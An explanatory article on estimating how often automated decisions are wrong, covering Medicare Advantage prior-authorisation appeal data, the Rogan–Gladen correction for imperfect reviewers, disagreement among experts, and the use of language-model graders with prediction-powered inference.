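Appeals get some decisions reviewed again without an audit, but as in Michigan, the people who appeal aren't a random sample. Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people, has unusually good data on this. Its insurers pay for some treatments only if they have approved them in advance, a requirement called *prior authorisation*. Some insurers use AI to review the requests, but the published figures don't separate those decisions from others.

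According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those, at least in part. These figures don't establish what share of all denials were mistakes. The 80.7% rate covers only appealed denials, and the successful appeals, which make up 9% of all denials, exclude any mistakes among the rest.

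For comparison, HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, drew a random sample of 250 denials from one week in June 2019 at 15 of the largest insurers. Healthcare coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some cases.

| Way of estimating wrongful denials in 2019 | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of appealed denials that insurers overturned | More than 80% |
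| Successful appeals as a share of all denials | About 6% |
| Share of randomly sampled denials that met Medicare's coverage rules | 13% |

The 13% comes from HHS OIG, and the other two figures follow from KFF's data. The re-review and the appeals measure slightly different things, since an appeal can succeed because the doctor supplies a missing document. Even so, applying the appeals' success rate to all denials would have given about six times the random sample's figure, while counting only successful appeals would have given about half of it.

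The success rate of appeals also depends heavily on the type of care denied. For admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, people appealed 18% of denials and won 95% of those appeals, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. A companion report found that insurers overturned 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals (ASHE). The office reasonably took the skilled nursing figures as a sign that some unappealed denials were wrong too, but the figures can't show how many.

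Appeal and overturn rates also differ between insurers. In KFF's 2024 data, people appealed 1.6% of Kaiser's denials and 19.9% of CVS Health's. Kaiser overturned 51% of appealed denials and Centene 95.5%. These differences could come from the original decisions, the patients, the paperwork or how each insurer handles appeals. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which may encourage insurers to reverse denials before that stage.

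Newer figures are harder to use. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025. That isn't necessarily an improvement on the earlier 80.7%, because the new figure covers fewer insurers and only non-urgent requests. The reporting rules also let insurers publish percentages without counts, so an insurer that reports overturning 0% of appealed denials may have rejected a thousand appeals or received none.

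Hardly anyone appeals against a grant, so if the benefits agency's model wrongly approves 2,000 applications, the appeals database will contain almost none of them. The auditor can still use successful appeals to test her own readers, by including some of those files in the blind re-review without the appeal papers. If the readers uphold refusals that the appeals team overturned on the same evidence, either the readers or the appeals team are making mistakes.

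### Correcting for the reader's own mistakes

A reader who re-reviews decisions will miss some errors and flag some decisions that were right. Suppose she finds a share *d* of the real errors and wrongly flags a share *a* of the correct decisions. If the true error rate is *e*, the share of records she flags follows the same formula as the override rate:

flagged = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *a* = *a* + *e* × (*d* − *a*)

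Subtracting *a* and dividing by *d* − *a* gives the true error rate:

*e* = (flagged − *a*) / (*d* − *a*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is using the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for AI graders.

Suppose the reader finds 90% of errors and flags 2% of the records. The result depends almost entirely on her false flags:

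| Correct decisions she wrongly flags | Calculation | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 / 0.90 | 2.2% |
| 1% | (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) | 1.1% |
| 2% | (0.02 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) | 0% |

False flags matter so much because nearly all the records are correct. In the middle row, 1,000 records contain about 11 errors, and she finds 10 of them. She also wrongly flags about 10 of the 989 correct decisions, so half of her flags are wrong.

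To use the correction, the auditor needs to know *d* and *a*. She can measure them by giving the reader files that a panel has already settled, without saying which files those are. But it takes many files to tell a false-flag rate of 1% from one of 2%. If the reader wrongly flags 2 of 200 correct decisions, the 95% interval for the false-flag rate is 0.3% to 3.6%. That uncertainty alone would allow a true error rate anywhere from zero to 1.9%.

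If the false-flag rate is higher than the share of records flagged, the correction formula gives a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an automated judge to find similar pairs among 65,704 pairs taken from different reviewers of scientific papers. In a test set, the judge had found 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%). The study set the corrected rate to zero for any group in which the judge flagged less than 3.2% of pairs. A zero produced this way also needs an upper bound. The study calculated its intervals by repeatedly resampling both the papers and the judge's test results.

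The correction also changes the agency's catch rate. Suppose the readers in the blind re-review find 90% of the model's errors and wrongly flag 1% of its correct recommendations. The estimated error rate then falls from 3% to 2.2% among accepted decisions and rises from 80% to 89% among overridden ones, which raises the catch rate from 35% to 45%. This assumes the readers are equally accurate in both groups, which may not be true if caseworkers mostly override difficult cases.

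### Experts who disagree

The correction needs a panel that knows the right answers, and experts often disagree. Suppose two experts independently read the 600 accepted decisions and each flags 18, with nine in common. They agree on 582 of the 600 decisions, or 97%, but nearly all of those are decisions that neither expert flagged. They agree on only a third of the 27 decisions that at least one of them flagged.

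The 18 disputed decisions may all be correct decisions that one expert wrongly flagged, in which case the sample may contain only nine errors. Or they may all be real errors that the other expert missed. In that case, each expert found 18 errors, nine of them in common, and there are probably more that neither found. The capture-recapture formula for incomplete logs gives an estimate of 18 × 18 / 9 = 36 errors. The agency's catch rate would be 52% with nine errors in the sample and 21% with 36.

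A third expert can settle the disputed files, but the auditor should also give that expert some files that neither of the first two flagged, to look for errors they both missed. She should ask the experts to separate decisions that broke a rule from those they would merely have made differently. If the rules let a caseworker choose how much weight to give an irregular income, two opposite decisions may both be acceptable. In that case she should report the disputed files as a separate group and give the error rate with and without them.

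### Language models as graders

A language model could re-read all 120,000 decisions for a small fraction of what people would cost. Many AI developers already measure their systems this way. For example, OpenAI's deployment simulations use a model grader to measure every rate of bad behaviour, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements "have been validated but may be imperfect".

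Reading every record removes sampling error but not the grader's mistakes. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This grader overstates a system's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the figure is above 75%. If 3% of the agency's accepted decisions are wrong, it will flag 11.8% of them, almost four times the true error rate.

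The Rogan–Gladen correction turns 11.8% back into 3%, but only if the auditor knows the grader's error rates. If the grader wrongly flags 9% of correct decisions instead of 10%, the answer should be 4.6%, and if it wrongly flags 11%, the answer should be 1.4%. Lee and colleagues give a formula for an interval that includes this uncertainty. Once the grader has read a very large number of records, the interval's width depends almost entirely on how many records people have labelled to test the grader.

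A grader may also be better at judging one system than another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a grader's quality by *d* − *a*, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. He had two models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, answer exam questions in several subjects. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 when grading Gemma 3. When he used the same correction for both models in biology, he got a confident but wrong answer about which was more accurate.

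This could easily happen when the agency replaces its model in October. Suppose people test the grader on the old model's decisions and find that it catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct decisions. The new model makes more errors, 4% instead of 3%, but gives more convincing reasons for them, so the grader catches only 40% of them while still wrongly flagging 10% of correct decisions. It therefore flags 11.2% of the new model's decisions. Correcting that figure with the rates measured on the old model gives an estimated error rate of 2%. The new model then seems to have reduced the error rate from 3% to 2%, when the rate actually rose to 4%.

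Fiedler therefore recommends testing the grader separately on each model and publishing both values of J. A small difference in J is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that it is safe to apply the same correction to both models, because a small remaining bias can still change the result of a close comparison.

A second AI judge is a weaker check than human labels. Sheahan and Carroll had an OpenAI model judge 15 models from four companies, and they acknowledge that it might have been "marking its own homework". When they switched to another OpenAI model as judge, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order, so the ranking depended little on which of the two they used. But both judges came from the same company and could share a bias, so only comparison with human labels can show whether either was right.

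### Combining model and human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a few human labels with many from a model. It starts from the error rate people found in a random sample and uses the grader to adjust for an unlucky draw. In the version Fiedler tested, the formula is:

estimate = human error rate in the sample + λ × (grader's flag rate in the whole log − grader's flag rate in the sample)

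Suppose people find 18 errors in a sample of 600 accepted decisions, or 3%. The grader flags 14% of the sample but only 11.8% of all accepted decisions, so the error rate is probably slightly higher in the sample than overall. The method sets λ, the weight given to the grader, to make the estimate as precise as possible. For the grader in Lee and colleagues' example, λ would be about 0.17, which gives 3% + 0.17 × (11.8% − 14%) = 2.6%. If the grader were useless, λ would be close to zero and the auditor would report the human result.

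Researchers disagree about when to use prediction-powered inference instead of the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because prediction-powered inference can be biased when the human-labelled records have a different error rate from the rest. Rogan–Gladen still works in that case, as long as the grader's accuracy depends only on whether a decision is right or wrong. But in Fiedler's simulations, prediction-powered inference performed much better when the grader was poor or its quality differed between models. An auditor can avoid Lee and colleagues' main objection by drawing the records for human labelling at random from the log she is testing.

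The choice of method matters a great deal when errors are rare. The table compares ways of using 600 human re-reviews when 3% of accepted decisions are wrong. The weaker grader comes from Lee and colleagues' example, and the stronger one finds 90% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct decisions. The figures are standard errors in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Method | Weaker grader | Stronger grader |
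|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.1 | 0.51 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| People read 300 flagged and 300 unflagged decisions | 0.57 | 0.32 |

With the weaker grader, the Rogan–Gladen correction is three times less precise than using the human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference improves on those labels only slightly, because most of this grader's flags are wrong.

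The method in the last row uses the grader only to divide the log into two groups for stratified sampling. It does best with both graders. However, the 300 unflagged decisions would contain only about three errors with the weaker grader and one with the stronger, so the auditor should calculate the interval in a way that suits small counts. People still judge every decision that enters the estimate, so a bad grader makes the result less precise but can't bias it.
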